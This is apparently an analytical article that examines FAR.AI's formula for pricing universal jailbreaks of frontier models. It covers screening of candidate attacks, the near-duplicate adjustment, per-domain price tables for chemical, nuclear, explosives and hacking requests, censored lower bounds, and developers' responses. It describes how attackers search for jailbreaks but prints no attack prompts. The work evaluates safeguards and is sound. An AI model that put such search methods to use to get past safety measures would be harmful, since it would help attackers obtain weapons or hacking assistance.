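The attacker in FAR.AI's formula tests candidates one at a time, in random order. He tries each on eight requests and discards it if fewer than four succeed. He gives the survivors 95 more attempts, for a total of 103, which is about how many it takes to distinguish an attack that works 85% of the time from one that works 75% of the time. He stops at the first candidate that succeeds on at least 75% of them. The estimated price is

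c × (8 + 95s) × V/W × D

- **c** is the average price of an attempt, based on the length of the text and what the developer charges for it.
- **s** is the share of candidates that pass the eight-request screen.
- **V/W** is the number of candidates he must test for each one that works. V is the number in the pool, and W is the number expected to pass both the screen and the longer test.
- **D** raises the price if the successful candidates resemble one another.

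To calculate D, Timm and colleagues compare the techniques in each pair of candidates, leaving out any that all candidates share. The overlap is the number of techniques the two have in common divided by the number that appear in either. If n candidates are equally likely to succeed and every pair has an overlap of r, then

D = 1 + (n − 1)r

D is 1 for ten successes with nothing in common and 10 for ten identical successes, which therefore count as one.

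This example uses invented values:

| Factor | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Price per attempt | | $0.05 |
| Attempts per candidate, if 7% pass the screen | 8 + 95 × 0.07 | 14.65 |
| Candidates per success, if 20 of 1,000 work | 1,000 / 20 | 50 |
| Near-duplicates, if each pair has an overlap of 0.1 | 1 + 19 × 0.1 | 2.9 |
| Price | 0.05 × 14.65 × 50 × 2.9 | $106 |

An attacker who skips the screen and tries every candidate 103 times would pay $747. FAR.AI's estimates for chemical requests to Grok 4.5 are similar, at $102 with the screen and $719 without it. The ratio of those prices implies about 7% of the candidates passed the screen, assuming the screen discarded almost none that worked.

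The adjustment for near-duplicates is harder to justify than the other factors. Without it, the price in the example would be $37. Timm and colleagues argue that ten versions of one idea are one weakness, and that a model with ten independent weaknesses is cheaper to break. This matters to a developer, who may be able to stop all ten versions with one repair. But an attacker who picks candidates at random has the same chance of finding one of ten that work, whether or not those ten are similar.

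If all 1,000 candidates worked, the attacker would succeed on his first try. But with an overlap of 0.1 between each pair, D would still multiply the price by about 101. The formula therefore tends to overstate the price most for the weakest models.

This may explain why the plain average and the formula give different results for Grok's weakest domain. Hacking is the cheapest domain by the plain average, at $24 per universal jailbreak, but by the formula it costs $206, the most of the four domains in which the search found a universal jailbreak. If hacking had many successful candidates that resembled each other, the adjustment would have raised its price the most.

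### How the attacker's method changes the price

The formula gives these prices for an attacker who screens candidates and one who doesn't:

| Domain | Grok 4.5, with screen | Grok 4.5, no screen | Gemini 3.1 Pro, with screen | Gemini 3.1 Pro, no screen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | $102 | $719 | $307 | $3,300 |
| Radiological and nuclear | $136 | $838 | $393 | $2,800 |
| Explosives | $164 | $925 | $316 | $1,900 |
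| Hacking | $206 | $954 | $581 | $6,200 |

The models and the candidates are the same in both cases. FAR.AI rates safeguards as weak if the price is below $500, moderate up to $5,000 and strong above that. On this scale, Gemini's safeguards against hacking requests are moderate against the first attacker and strong against the second, even though the search found universal jailbreaks for them.

The models' ranking by price is more stable than the prices themselves. When Timm and colleagues varied the length of the screen from 0 to 30 attempts, the median price across the five domains ranged from $122 to $925 for Grok and from $285 to $3,300 for Gemini. Grok was cheaper at every setting.

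They also varied the threshold for a universal jailbreak and found that the estimated price falls as the threshold rises. This happens because, by their formula, the attacker needs 142 attempts to confirm a candidate at a threshold of 60%, but only 25 at 90%. The search itself can't get easier at a higher threshold, since every attack that works on 90% of requests also meets the 60% threshold.

All these prices assume a random search, and choosing candidates well makes a much bigger difference. With the expert's list, an attacker would test 1.3 candidates on average to find one that is universal in some domain of Grok 4.5, compared with 16 from the random list. For Gemini, the averages are 2.2 and 56. The cost falls by a smaller factor than the number of candidates, because more of the expert's candidates pass the screen and need the longer test.

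At five cents an attempt, testing 1.3 candidates would cost about $7, even if the attacker ran the full 103 attempts on each. An expert who charges $100 an hour earns that in four minutes. Labour, which FAR.AI's figures don't include, could therefore make up nearly the whole price for an attacker who has to hire someone.

The estimates also leave out the work of collecting the techniques and building the software that combines them, and the cost of replacing accounts that the developer closes. Timm and colleagues say their estimates apply to an attacker who already has FAR.AI's tools. For anyone else, they regard the figures as a guide to which model is harder to break, not as an actual price.

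### What ">$14.2k" means

FAR.AI lists the price as ">$14.2k" where the search found no universal jailbreak, which was the case for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in all five domains, and for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in biology. These results are censored, so they give only a lower bound on the price. By the rule of three, up to 0.3% of random candidates could still work, so the attacker would have to test at least 333 on average to find one.

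Timm and colleagues say they are 95% confident that an attacker would have to spend at least $14,200 to find a universal jailbreak, if one exists. This claim is too strong, because the formula estimates the average cost. Even if the average were exactly $14,200, an attacker searching at random would have roughly a 10% chance of success after spending a tenth of that.

The limit is also the same for all four models, which is odd because the formula includes what each developer charges. A more expensive model should have a higher limit. The limit should also depend on whether the attacker screens his candidates. A candidate that fails the screen takes 8 attempts instead of 103, so screening could make the limit up to 13 times lower. Yet FAR.AI lists $14,200 both for the attacker who screens and for the one who doesn't. With 1,000 candidates, the formula gives that amount if each attempt costs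 $0.41 without a screen, or $5.32 with a screen that no candidate passes.

Timm and colleagues don't explain the identical entries. They probably applied the same cap to every model, because when they vary the formula's settings, they describe one cap per setting rather than one per model. If $14,200 is the right cap for the attacker who doesn't screen, the cap for the one who does could be as low as $1,100.

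A limit of $1,100 would still be higher than any price FAR.AI estimated for Grok or Gemini with a screen, so the order of the models wouldn't change. But it would undermine FAR.AI's claim that the cost of breaking a model varies more than a hundredfold. The announcement supports this claim by comparing $58 with $14,000, although the first figure is a plain average and the second comes from the formula. The formula puts the lowest price at $102, so the known gap would be about elevenfold. A limit of $1,100 would also be too low to show that the safeguards deserve the rating "strong".

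The entries also cover only the kind of attack tested. FAR.AI fixed every candidate in advance and excluded adaptive attacks. Timm and colleagues note that adaptive attacks can work especially well against the best-defended models, but running them against every model and request would have cost too much. In an interview summarised in The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, FAR.AI's chief executive, Adam Gleave, says the test is deliberately not the hardest possible.

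A universal jailbreak exists for at least one of the two models that resisted every candidate. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* reports one that got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks, and AISI had found others for GPT-5.6 before its release. The ">$14.2k" for GPT-5.6 Sol is therefore weak evidence of what a determined attacker with other methods would pay.

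### The Minimal Standard

FAR.AI published its results together with a Minimal Standard for Safeguards, which requires developers to ensure that no known or easily found version of the listed attacks can reliably get practical help with hacking or weapons in the tested domains. The standard sets no minimum price for a jailbreak. A model that meets it may still be insecure, but one that fails lacks defences that other developers already use. The hundreds of universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro are enough to show that both models fail, regardless of whether the dollar formula is accurate.

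A developer could also meet the standard by blocking only these techniques. FAR.AI gave developers an unredacted version of the report so that they could improve their safeguards. If the price of jailbreaking a model rises in a later edition, its safeguards may have improved in general, or the developer may have fixed only the listed weaknesses. Adding new techniques to the test would help distinguish the two, and FAR.AI plans to add some.

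An attacker can also choose which model to attack. Someone who wants help with a chemical weapon and has FAR.AI's tools would pay an estimated $102, because he can use Grok 4.5. Stronger safeguards on Claude don't change that price, and better ones on Gemini wouldn't either. This assumes that Grok's answers would be as useful to him as other models' answers, which FAR.AI didn't test.

Rohin Shah, who directs Google DeepMind's work on AGI safety and alignment, responded that the results were not a comprehensive assessment of Gemini's safety, because some jailbreaks are more severe than others. A price doesn't measure how much harm an attacker could do with the answers. In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, proposed a rating system that addresses this. It grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of use, much like Anthropic's draft scale (Ferreira,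 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*). Anthropic attributed its result to sustained investment in safeguards, while OpenAI and SpaceXAI, the developer of Grok, didn't comment.

The July prices are for models that now have successors. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* covers some of the newer models, but it reports the chance that a single attempt succeeds rather than a price. For chemical weapons, that chance is 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. If each attempt cost five cents, a success would cost about $0.90 on Gemini and $3.60 on GPT. Those amounts would buy one harmful answer on average, so they can't be compared with FAR.AI's prices for an attack that works on most requests in a domain.
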